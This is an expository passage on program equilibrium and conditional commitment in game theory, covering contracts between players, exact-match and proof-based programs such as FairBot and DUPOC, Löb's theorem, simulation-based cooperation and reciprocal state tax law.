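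Peters and Szentes's contracts bind the players directly, without delegates. The players need a legal system to provide redress if somebody breaks a contract. A contract can limit a player to a set of moves and leave the final choice until everyone has seen the contracts. A player can therefore keep every option open, which guarantees at least the minmax payoff. Peters and Szentes prove that, when all players have the same information, contracts can support any combination of definite moves that gives each player at least that much. The contracts can also include joint lotteries of the kind that Kalai and colleagues describe, as long as the probabilities are rational numbers.

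The language can define some rules that no computer could evaluate. Peters and Szentes accept this to avoid having to exclude programs that never stop. A computer could evaluate the contracts in the equilibria they construct for players with the same information, so a judge would not face such a rule there.

### When one player knows more

The folk theorem fails when players have private information. A contract can depend on Ann's private information only if that information affects which contract she signs, and then everyone who reads her contract learns something about that information.

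Peters and Szentes demonstrate the problem with a game in which Ann knows which of two equally likely situations she and Ben are in, but Ben does not. Each player chooses left or right:

| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Situation 1: Ben left | Situation 1: Ben right | Situation 2: Ben left | Situation 2: Ben right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann left** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann right** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

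Ann and Ben want to choose left in situation 1 and right in situation 2, which gives each of them 3. A central *mechanism designer*, a neutral party whose instructions are binding, can arrange this by asking Ann which situation they are in and then telling both players what to do. If Ann lied, she would get 2 instead of 3. If either player refused to take part, they would play the original game, in which Ann averages 1 and Ben 2.5, so both agree.

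Contracts cannot achieve the same result. To choose correctly, Ben has to react to Ann's contract, so Ann must sign a different contract in each situation. But Ben could then sign a contract that leaves him free to choose after reading hers. Suppose he does this in situation 1, and Ann punishes him by choosing left with probability *p*. He gets 4 − *p* by choosing left and 5*p* − 1 by choosing right. Ann hurts him most by setting *p* to 5/6, but he still gets about 3.17, which is more than 3, so he breaks the agreement. The calculation for situation 2 is the same with left and right exchanged.

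The designer does better because Ben must decide whether to take part before he learns anything. Under contracts, he gets the information even when he is about to misuse it.

Private information does not always cause this loss. In another of Peters and Szentes's examples, the informed player can hold the other to 0 in either situation, so deviating is not worthwhile even for a player who has learned which situation it is. They also prove that contracts can do everything a designer can if each player's payoffs depend only on that player's own information and the players' information is statistically independent. Simple auction models often make both assumptions. Under these assumptions, bidders learn nothing about what the item is worth to them by learning about the others. The others can also punish a deviator with a random mixture of moves that does not depend on what they know, so reading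 their contracts does not help the deviator escape the punishment.

Other kinds of conditional commitment rule out fewer payoffs. Forges (2013) shows in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* that they can reach every feasible payoff that is *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player would gain by acting as if they had different information, and individually rational given what each player knows. In the game above, the payoff of 3 each meets both conditions. If Ben does not know the situation, Ann can hold him to an average of 1.5 by choosing right in situation 1 and left in situation 2.

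DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) explain in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that a player's contract in Peters and Szentes's model reveals information even to someone who does not cooperate, which leaves the player who has to punish open to exploitation. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose devices that reveal information only if the other side has submitted the agreed device, so a player who deviates does not get the information and is easier to punish.

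The paper illustrates this with two countries in a dispute over territory. One country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors who checked the army would also discover where it was vulnerable. The country may refuse the inspection and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid. With a conditional device, it could admit the inspectors only if the other country had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

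The devices reveal information in a form that others can verify, so players cannot lie about it, and DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the incentive compatibility requirement. This widens the range of possible agreements, but an inspector or a computer must be able to check the information. A country can show its army to inspectors, but it is harder to see how Ann could prove how much she values an outcome.

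The table compares the main forms of commitment. Unless it mentions private information, it assumes that all players know the same things.

| Form of commitment | What it can depend on | Payoffs it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the delegate's own move | That move | No more than a fixed order achieves |
| Target contract | The outcome | Those of every individually rational outcome, in Polo and Tedeschi's version |
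| Interdependent pay contract | The outcome and the other contract | A folk theorem that also covers hidden action, proved by Katz |
| Tennenholtz's programs | The other program's text | All individually rational payoffs that independent randomising can produce |
| Devices of Kalai and colleagues | The other device | All feasible and individually rational payoffs for two players, including those that need a joint lottery |
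| Contracts of Peters and Szentes | The codes of the other contracts | A folk theorem, but in general less than a central designer achieves when players have private information |
| Devices of DiGiovanni and Clifton | The other devices and the information they reveal | With private information, all feasible payoffs that are individually rational given what each player knows |

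## When the same commitment is worded differently

Ann and Ben can want the same commitment and still write it differently. Suppose both submit the exact-match program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself, but Ben adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips:

```
# Written by Ben
IF the other program's text = my text
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

Ann's program finds a line in Ben's text that its own text lacks, so it defects. Ben's program also finds a difference and defects, so each player gets 1 instead of 3. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the same example and adds that versions written in C++ and Python would also defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible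 cliques.

The comment has no effect on how the program runs, but it changes what "my text" refers to. Ben's program therefore follows the same rule as Ann's but cooperates with a different partner. He would do even worse with a program that responded to every opponent exactly as Ann's does but had a different text. His program would cooperate with Ann's, because Ann's program cooperates with its own text. Ann's program would defect because the texts differ, so Ben would get 0 and Ann 5.

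Now suppose there are *n* versions of the exact-match program that differ only in their comments, and each player picks one at random. Whichever version Ann picks, Ben picks the same one with probability 1/*n*. Her expected payoff is

3 × 1/*n* + 1 × (1 − 1/*n*) = 1 + 2/*n*.

| Number of versions *n* | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

A program with ten places where a blank line is optional has 1,024 versions, which brings the expected payoff down to about 1.002. Neither player can raise it alone, because if Ben picks a version at random, all *n* versions give Ann the same average payoff, and any other program gives her at most 1.

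Real players would probably find some versions more obvious than others. If each submits the most obvious one with probability *s*, and otherwise submits something the other never would, the average payoff is 1 + 2*s*². That is 2.62 when *s* is 0.9 and 1.5 when *s* is 0.5.

### Why a program cannot test for equivalence

It would help if a program could ignore the wording and test whether two texts make the same move against every opponent, but no algorithm can do this for all programs.

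To see why, suppose somebody had a tester that always gave the right answer. Let *K* be any calculation, which may or may not ever finish, and consider this program:

```
Run K for as many steps as the other program's text has characters
IF K has finished
THEN defect
ELSE cooperate
```

The program always stops, because it runs *K* for a limited number of steps. If *K* never finishes, the program cooperates with everybody. If *K* finishes after a million steps, the program defects against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters, and anyone can make a text that long by adding comments. The program therefore behaves like "always cooperate" exactly when *K* never finishes, so we could use the tester to find out whether any given calculation finishes.

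Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether it will finish. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applied the algorithm to its own text and then did the opposite, running forever if it was predicted to stop and stopping otherwise, so the prediction would always be wrong.

A program can respond to another program's description, but not in general to the function that the other program computes. Peters and Szentes give this limitation as one reason for not modelling contracts as computer programs. Their formal language can express the condition "the other contract is equivalent to this one", so a contract can depend on it, but this doesn't give a judge a way to check the condition. The contracts in their equilibria compare codes instead, so they punish a player who submits an equivalent contract with a different text.

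The result concerns a tester for *all* programs. It is easy to see that two particular programs behave alike if they differ only by a comment that neither reads. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so checking every branch should settle any case. A program in that language could hardly do the checking itself, since working through a text of arbitrary length takes a loop, but the computer that runs the programs could do it for the players.

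Ann could also use a cautious tester that sometimes returns "don't know", and have her program defect whenever it does. This would keep her safe, but she would cooperate only with texts the tester could recognise.

### Standard texts and normal forms

The simplest remedy is for the players to agree on one standard text, as when Ann sends Ben a file. They then have to agree on every character and avoid changing any by accident. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines for this game, which leaves less text to agree on, but that text must still match exactly.

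Another remedy is a list of acceptable texts, which Barasz and colleagues warn should include only programs that would cooperate in return. Suppose Ann adds Ben's exact-match program to her list while Ben leaves his program as it is. Her program recognises his and cooperates, but his program defects because her text differs from its own, so she gets 0. For both to cooperate, Ben's program must also accept Ann's new text, which now contains his. The players can write such a pair with Peters and Szentes's templates for contracts that refer to each other, but they have to agree in advance which texts to accept. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the reasoning about whom to trust outside the program.

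Before comparing the two texts, a program can run a routine that converts each one to a standard version, called a *normal form*. The routine might delete comments, reduce every gap to one space and rename the variables in order of appearance. Ben's comment would then not affect the comparison. But the routine is part of each program. If Ann's routine deletes only comments and Ben's also tidies the spacing, their programs contain different instructions. Neither routine removes that difference, so both programs defect. The players therefore still have to agree on the routine, though not on every character.

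A routine that removes too much is more dangerous than one that removes too little. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which branch the line belongs to. If Ann's routine deletes those spaces, Ben may be able to move the instruction to defect out of its branch, so that his program always defects, and still pass her test. Ann then gets 0, whereas a routine that removed too little would have left her with 1.

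No routine can give two programs the same normal form exactly when they behave alike. If one could, comparing normal forms would test whether any two programs are equivalent, which Turing's argument rules out. A normal form can remove only the kinds of difference its designers anticipated.

### Contracts that need no match

Contracts that pay according to the outcome do not have this problem. Ann could promise her delegate *w* "unless you cooperate and Ben's delegate defects", while Ben promises his delegate *w* "if I get at least 1". The contracts are worded very differently, but each pays *w* in the same three cases out of four. Each delegate works out what the other will earn from each move, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as before.

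Mutual cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the terms themselves differ. For example, if Ben sets his target at 3 while Ann leaves hers at 1, neither delegate can earn more by defecting against a cooperator.

When pay depends on outcomes, the contracts can be worded differently as long as the wording doesn't leave a delegate in doubt. Under the simple contract, Ann's delegate defects if she sees any chance that Ben's delegate will. So a clause in Ben's contract that might reward defection is enough to end cooperation, even if Ben didn't intend it to.

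An interdependent contract, whose terms depend on the contract the other side signed, can have the same fault as the exact-match program. Ann's contract rewards her delegate for cooperating if the other delegate "holds this same contract" and for defecting otherwise. Suppose Ben's copy has "I will pay" where Ann's has "I pay". If "the same" means the same characters, both delegates earn *w* only by defecting, and each principal gets 1 before wages.

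A court would be unlikely to read the clause that way. Kornhauser and MacLeod describe interpretation as turning a written document into obligations. They distinguish textualist courts, which rely only on the document, from contextualist courts, which also consider the negotiations, the parties' earlier dealings or the usual practice in the trade. Even a textualist judge reads for meaning rather than comparing characters, and would see that the extra "will" makes no difference.

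Ann's drafting can influence how a court reads the clause. Kornhauser and MacLeod report that in a model by Shavell (2007), where drafting is costly, the best method of interpretation enforces specific terms literally but sometimes overrides general ones. Under that method, a clause that says "identical word for word" would be as fragile as the exact-match program, while one that says "a contract to the same effect" would avoid that fragility. Real courts are less predictable. Kornhauser and MacLeod cite Goetz and Scott's (1980) observation that courts' rules often change obligations the parties had specified clearly.

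The delegates move before any court has ruled on whether the two contracts are the same. Suppose Ann's delegate assigns probability *r* to a court treating them as the same. The delegate then expects *rw* from cooperating and (1 − *r*)*w* from defecting, and so cooperates if *r* is more than one half. Cooperation can therefore survive a fair amount of doubt about the contracts' wording, whereas one extra character makes an exact-match program defect.

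However, the two delegates may judge the wording differently. If Ann's delegate puts *r* at 0.6 and Ben's puts it at 0.4, hers cooperates while his defects, and Ann gets 0. Two exact-match programs cannot fail this way, because either both find a match or neither does. Ben could even try to cause such a disagreement by including a clause that Ann's delegate will take for a harmless variation but his own delegate knows is a loophole.

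### Reciprocal taxes between states

American states have long had to decide whether another state's differently worded law matches their own. Peters and Szentes use the example of Pennsylvania's exemption for commuters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Revenue's *Personal Income Tax Guide*, the exemption is based on agreements with Indiana, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia.

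Legislatures have made this work without identical texts. The Code of Virginia's *Special cases in which nonresident need not file Virginia return* contains a general exemption for people who commute daily from another state. Among other conditions, the home state must have a tax credit "substantially similar in effect" to Virginia's and must "accord like treatment" to Virginians who commute the other way. Minnesota Statutes' *Income of Nonresidents, Reciprocity* requires the other state to allow "a similar exclusion".

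Virginia and Pennsylvania have also signed a joint agreement, which is a kind of standard text, but officials read it for its meaning. Virginia's terms can differ from partner to partner. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation, commuters from Kentucky must travel in every day, while those from Pennsylvania may spend up to 183 days a year in Virginia if they keep no home there.

An Indiana court had to decide whether an unconditional tax exemption could be "reciprocal" after Mabel Hinkle, a Californian, died owning property held in trust in Indiana. Indiana waived its inheritance tax if the deceased's home state had a "similar, reciprocal exemption". California exempted residents of every other state, whether or not those states exempted Californians, and Indiana's revenue department argued that this was not reciprocal. The Indiana Court of Appeals disagreed in *Indiana Department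 of State Revenue, Inheritance Tax Division v. American National Bank* (opinion by Shields, 1981). It held that California only had to exempt people from Indiana, and that the two laws did not have to be identical or depend on each other.

Peters and Szentes would define "reciprocal" more narrowly, since only a conditional law qualifies in their example. The exact-match program is just as strict, because it defects against a program that always cooperates. The Indiana court's reading extends cooperation to more partners but gives them no reason to make their own exemptions conditional.

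Courts and legislatures have also differed over whether a state that collects no tax is granting an exemption. In *Estate of Uihlein* (1945), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that New York granted an exemption even though it simply did not tax that kind of transfer. The court reasoned that a reciprocity law, unlike a contract offer, does not have to be accepted in its exact terms. An amendment of the same year, quoted in *State v. Estate of Robbins*, limited the exemption to people whose home state did impose a tax. Virginia's rules on a related tax credit, in the Virginia Administrative Code's *Credit for income taxes paid in another state; nonresidents*, do not count the absence of a tax as an exemption.

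An informal practice may not be enough either. In *Indiana Dept. of State Revenue, Inheritance Tax Division v. Griffith's Estate* (1959), an Indiana court refused an exemption to the estate of a Georgia resident who had owned shares in an Indiana company. The estate had argued that the two states' laws did not have to be identical in terms. As Shields later explained, the difficulty was that Georgia's officials seemed to have a choice about whether to collect the tax, not that the laws were worded differently. No statute or court ruling assured Indiana residents that the officials would not collect it.

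Other disputes are about who is covered. A doctor who lived in New Jersey and practised in Philadelphia claimed that the two states' agreement exempted his profits of $33,798.91 from Pennsylvania's tax. Judge Colins ruled in 1984 that the agreement covered only "compensation", such as an employee's wages, and not the profits of a self-employed doctor. The Virginia Department of Taxation (2014) reached a similar conclusion about a Virginian paid by a Pennsylvania university to teach a class abroad. The department first treated his fee as compensation but changed its reading when he appealed.

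These disputes affected people whose coverage under the arrangements was unclear, while ordinary commuters could still use them. If the states had compared texts character by character, any difference would have ended the exemption for everybody. But interpretation can be slow. The Wisconsin court decided what August Uihlein's heirs owed six years after he died in 1939. Ann and Ben's delegates have to move without waiting for a ruling.

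Interpretation also gives a third party some influence over the result. If two states each exempt the other's residents only on condition that the other does the same, mutual exemption and mutual taxation are both consistent with the laws. A court could choose exemption because that was evidently what the laws were meant to achieve. Peters and Szentes object that relying on an outside mediator to choose the outcome defeats the purpose of using contracts to decentralise the decision. Their objection is weaker when the outsider only has to recognise that two differently worded commitments have the same effect.

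The fragility comes from comparing texts, whether a person or a program compares them. A clerk who accepted only word-for-word copies of Pennsylvania's law would reject Virginia's, just as Ann's program rejects Ben's because of a comment. A program can avoid this problem by responding to what the other program will do, which it can work out by searching for a proof or by running the other program.

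## Programs that respond to behaviour instead of text

Both methods seem to have the same problem. If Ann's program has to predict what Ben's will do, and Ben's has to predict what Ann's will do, neither seems able to finish first. A theorem of logic solves this for programs that search for proofs, and a little randomness solves it for programs that run each other.

### Cooperation by proof

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a proof in it is a finite text that a computer can check line by line. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can describe programs because every program's text has a code number. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof about its opponent:

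```
IF Peano Arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with this one
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. Ben can therefore get at most 3 against it.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Mutual cooperation is consistent, since each program would have correctly proved that the other cooperates. Mutual defection looks consistent too, since neither program would have had any cooperation to prove. Defection may seem more likely, because Ann's program apparently has to prove that Ben's program proves that Ann's program proves something, and so on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and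 faculty, and around 95 per cent predicted defection.

In fact both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P*" and ⊢ *P* for "the system proves *P*". Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that *P* is true whenever it has a proof, then it can prove *P* itself. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, even though we expect anything with a proof to be true.

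To apply the theorem, let *A* be the statement that Ann's program cooperates with Ben's, and *B* the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's. The system can prove each of these lines:

1. □*B* → *A*, because Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's will.
2. □*A* → *B*, because Ben's program follows the same rule.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements together yields a proof of each.
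4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), which follows from lines 1 to 3.
5. *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since the system proves both *A* and *B*, each program's search succeeds and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let *L* be the sentence "if there is a proof of *L*, then *P*". Peters and Szentes's templates show how to write such a sentence without circularity. Suppose there is a proof of *L*. The system can also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of *P*, and by line 4 a proof of *P* makes *P* true. So if there is a proof of *L*, then *P* is true. This statement is *L*, so the reasoning proves *L*, and *P* follows.

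The argument favours cooperation because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects otherwise, so only a prediction of cooperation can be self-fulfilling.

The argument doesn't require the two programs' texts to match, so Ben can add comments or use another programming language. Critch (2016) describes this kind of cooperation as "agnostic of the opponent's implementation". According to Barasz and colleagues, the two programs can even search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both contain a suitable common core.

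FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives Ann 3 when she could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

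PrudentBot's extra check needs a formal system stronger than Peano Arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires showing that Peano Arithmetic contains no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates, so the check has to assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot adds this assumption as an axiom because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

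### Limiting the length of proofs

Ann could not submit FairBot as it stands, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch and colleagues therefore study programs that consider only proofs of at most *k* characters. One is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with this limit. Another is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

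The limit can change the outcome. Suppose Ann submits CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters, and Ben submits a program that always defects. No proof that Ben's program defects fits in 10 characters, so Ann's program finds none, cooperates and earns her 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects, and she gets 1. DUPOC is safe at any limit because it defects if it finds no proof. But if the limit is too low, two DUPOCs will both defect.

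Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that a high enough limit solves this. Here □ₖ*P* means "there is a proof of *P* with at most *k* characters", and *P*(*k*) is a statement that mentions *k*, such as "two DUPOCs with limit *k* cooperate". If the system can prove that □ₖ*P*(*k*) → *P*(*k*) for all large *k*, then for every *k* above some threshold, *P*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters.

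The proof fits within the limit because it can refer to a long search without carrying it out. Writing the number 1,000,000 takes seven digits, and the length of the whole proof likewise grows much more slowly than *k*. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

Limits on proof length cause more trouble when a statement is true only because some other search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The search cannot find such a proof, because the program would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false, so the program defects. If the system could always prove, within *k* characters, what a program does after a search of length *k* fails, it could prove that this program defects, and the search would have succeeded.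 Proving that a search failed can therefore take more characters than the search allowed.

This matters for PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent would defect against a defector. If the opponent also relies on proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search would fail. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both of its searches. Whether two copies cooperate, and so whether each player gets 3 or 1, depends on an open question about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no short contradiction. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to limited proofs with the right parameters. They do for DUPOC, but this is unsettled for PrudentBot with a single limit.

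### When the search finds nothing

DUPOC and CUPOD each look for a proof about the opponent's move and copy the move they prove. If they find no proof, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Despite this more generous default, two CUPODs with a high enough limit defect against each other. They look for proofs of defection, so this time the self-fulfilling prediction is defection.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They saw a possible argument from symmetry, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other. But the argument had a gap, since the proof system might treat the two moves differently, making a proof about cooperation longer than the corresponding proof about defection.

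Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 by specifying a system that treats the moves alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, two constants for cooperation and defection, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure proof length by counting symbols. Swapping the two constants then turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

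Swapping cooperation and defection throughout a match between DUPOC and CUPOD turns each program into the other, and every search succeeds or fails exactly as before. The result is the same match with the players' places swapped and both moves reversed, which is possible only if the two programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every limit *k*, provided both programs use the same one.

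With the payoffs of the running example and a high enough limit, the results are:

| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben submits DUPOC | Ben submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann submits DUPOC** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Ann submits CUPOD** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

If these are the only two programs available, Ann and Ben each do better with DUPOC, whatever the other submits. A player's choice of what to do without a proof can therefore make the difference between the best joint outcome and the worst outcome for that player. Critch and colleagues conclude that organisations that cooperate only because they cannot predict each other should adopt a policy closer to DUPOC before revealing how they work.

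Duclaux and colleagues also found a program that defects against everyone when the limit is high enough, although its rule seems meant only to prevent exploitation. The program defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you will defect", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program defects would show that "I cooperate" is false, which would prove the whole statement and cause the program to defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists when the limit is high enough.

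The corresponding rule for cooperation works much better. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will cooperate" cannot be exploited, and it cooperates with a copy of itself and with DUPOC.

Errors of this kind are easy to miss when checking by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues used the proof language Lean to check their results by computer. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proofs.

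### Cooperation by simulation

Ann's program could also run Ben's program and copy its move, but two programs that did this to each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by making the program cooperate outright with a small probability *e*:

```
WITH probability e
     cooperate
OTHERWISE
     run the other program against this one
     make the move that it makes
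```

Suppose both players submit this program. Ann's program may run Ben's, which may run Ann's again, and so on, but each run has a chance *e* of ending the chain. The probability that the chain continues beyond *n* runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is about half a per cent when *e* is 0.1 and *n* is 50. This probability approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/*e* runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that move, so both players' programs cooperate.

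A defector can exploit the chance of outright cooperation. If Ben's program always defects, Ann's cooperates with probability *e*. Ben then gets 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*, and Ann gets 1 − *e*.

To find Ben's best reply, suppose his program cooperates with probability *p* when it plays against Ann's. Her program cooperates with probability *a* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and Ben's average payoff is

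3*pa* + 5(1 − *p*)*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = −(1 − *e*)*p*² + (3 − 5*e*)*p* + 1 + 4*e*.

At *p* = 1, Ben's payoff is 3 and its slope is 1 − 3*e*. Because the curve bends downwards, Ben does best to cooperate fully if this slope is zero or positive, which means *e* is at most 1/3.

Checking only unconditional defection would have given the wrong limit. Ben gains nothing by always defecting as long as 1 + 4*e* is at most 3, which would allow *e* to be as high as 1/2. But if *e* is 0.4, he can average about 3.02 by cooperating five times out of six, compared with 2.6 by always defecting.

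The limit is 1/3 because Ben would gain from defecting if *e* were any larger. If he defects with a small probability *q*, he gains about 2*q* by getting 5 instead of 3. Ann's program then cooperates less often, by (1 − *e*)*q*, and Ben loses 3 each time it defects while he cooperates. His loss is therefore about 3(1 − *e*)*q*, which is at least as large as his gain if *e* is at most 1/3.

Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the repeated version of the running game, a player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. With a discount factor δ, the player makes no net gain if 3δ is at least 2. The condition for Oesterheld's program is the same, with 1 − *e* in place of δ.

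The limit also depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and in that game *e* can be as high as 2/3.

A smaller *e* leaves less for a defector to exploit but makes the chain longer:

| *e* | Payoff of an unconditional defector | Average number of runs in a chain between two copies |
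|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 100 |

This assumes that Ben's program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, Ben would have it cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. In Oesterheld's construction, the program receives the same input both times, and whoever runs the programs must not give it any other clue.

### Which payoffs simulation can reach

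Oesterheld's program runs only one simulation at a time, which is a problem when there are more than two players. Suppose three players submit programs that each simulate both of the others unless they stop outright, which they do with probability *e*. When *e* is small, each run starts almost two new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues show that if *e* is below one half, such programs may never finish. With *e* at 0.1, the chance that they finish is one in nine.

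Their own programs simulate a repeated game. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers and simulates as many earlier rounds as there are numbers before the first one below *e*. If there are none, it makes an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs with the first few random numbers removed, which places them in earlier rounds, and then responds to the whole history. Simulated programs are always in an earlier round than the program that runs them, so the process must end.

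The payoffs these programs can support depend on whether they all receive the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that do, showing that they can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minmax level, including payoffs that need a joint lottery. In the game of fighting and relinquishing, for instance, they can give each player 5.

If each program has its own random numbers, the range of enforceable outcomes is smaller. In the running example, suppose the players agree that Ben always cooperates while Ann cooperates 40 per cent of the time, which gives Ann an average of 4.2 and Ben 1.2. Text-matching programs can enforce this because any change to Ben's text makes Ann's program defect for certain, but a simulation gives Ann's program only a sample of what Ben's does.

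Ben can take advantage of this by defecting a quarter of the time. He can arrange his random choices so that Ann's program sees a defection in at most a quarter of cases, independently of what his program does in the real game. Ann's program therefore still cooperates at least 30 per cent of the time, and Ben averages at least 1.225 instead of 1.2. The condition that Cooper and colleagues derive rules out every such plan in which Ben always cooperates and Ann does so less than half the time, but mutual cooperation satisfies it.

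Running another player's program twice can deter exploitation that a single run would allow. In one example, a player has $3 and can keep it or send it to another player, which doubles it. The recipient can be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep all $6. Suppose the sender's program runs the recipient's once and sends the money if the result is fair. A recipient who is greedy a quarter of the time then receives the money three times out of four and averages $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If the sender's program instead runs the recipient's twice and requires a fair result both times, the recipient can no longer earn more by sometimes being greedy. The recipient's program does not simulate any other program in this example, so running it twice does not start an endless chain of simulations.

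Simulation-based programs also cannot reach some payoffs without shared random numbers, at least if they cannot punish an opponent by never halting. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally. If one pirate tries to run off with more, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a thief. Programs that compare texts can keep the split at 10 each, because both other pirates will certainly notice a changed program and hire lawyers. With separate simulations, sometimes only one of them notices.

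### Mixing the designs

If Ann chooses a proof-based program and Ben a simulation-based one, their commitments differ in method as well as wording. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the two programs still cooperate.

Let *S* be the statement that Ben's simulation-based program cooperates with Ann's FairBot. If there is a proof of *S*, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does Ben's program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. A proof of *S* would therefore make *S* true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. FairBot finds it, and both programs cooperate.

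The same paper proves that FairBot, PrudentBot, Oesterheld's program and the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, you will cooperate" all cooperate with one another. Any pair of them is an equilibrium, as long as *e* is within the limit for the game's payoffs. The exact-match program does not cooperate with any of them.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with Oesterheld's program. In its original form, it requires a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector, but Oesterheld's program cooperates with such a defector with probability *e*. If *e* is 0.1, PrudentBot has to accept an opponent that defects against the defector 90 per cent of the time. If it requires a higher rate, it defects against Oesterheld's program, which then cooperates only 10 per cent of the time.

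These results give Ann and Ben much more freedom than a standard text does, but they do not cover every program that responds to behaviour. CUPOD, for example, responds to behaviour but gets 0 against DUPOC. The paper mostly leaves out limits on the length of proofs, so it does not settle the question that Duclaux and colleagues raise about PrudentBot.

Proof-based programs can also handle opponents whose choices are partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and the limit is high enough, two copies both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent if their random choices are independent.

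### What prediction costs

The simplest way to look for a proof is to try every possible text in turn, but the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. In Fortnow's model, each step of computation reduces a player's payoff. If each step multiplies the payoff by 1 − 10⁻¹², a payoff of 3 falls below 1 after about 1.1 trillion steps. Even with an alphabet of two symbols and one step per text, the search has taken that many steps by the time it reaches texts of about 40 symbols, which are far too short to hold a proof about another program.

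Critch and colleagues point out that Löb's theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Ann and Ben could arrange this by supplying a suggested proof with their programs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the proof would have to suit the opponent's program, so it becomes harder to prepare as the possible designs vary more. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs with a better search method, and left implementing this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues avoid the search by proving what the programs would do instead of running them.

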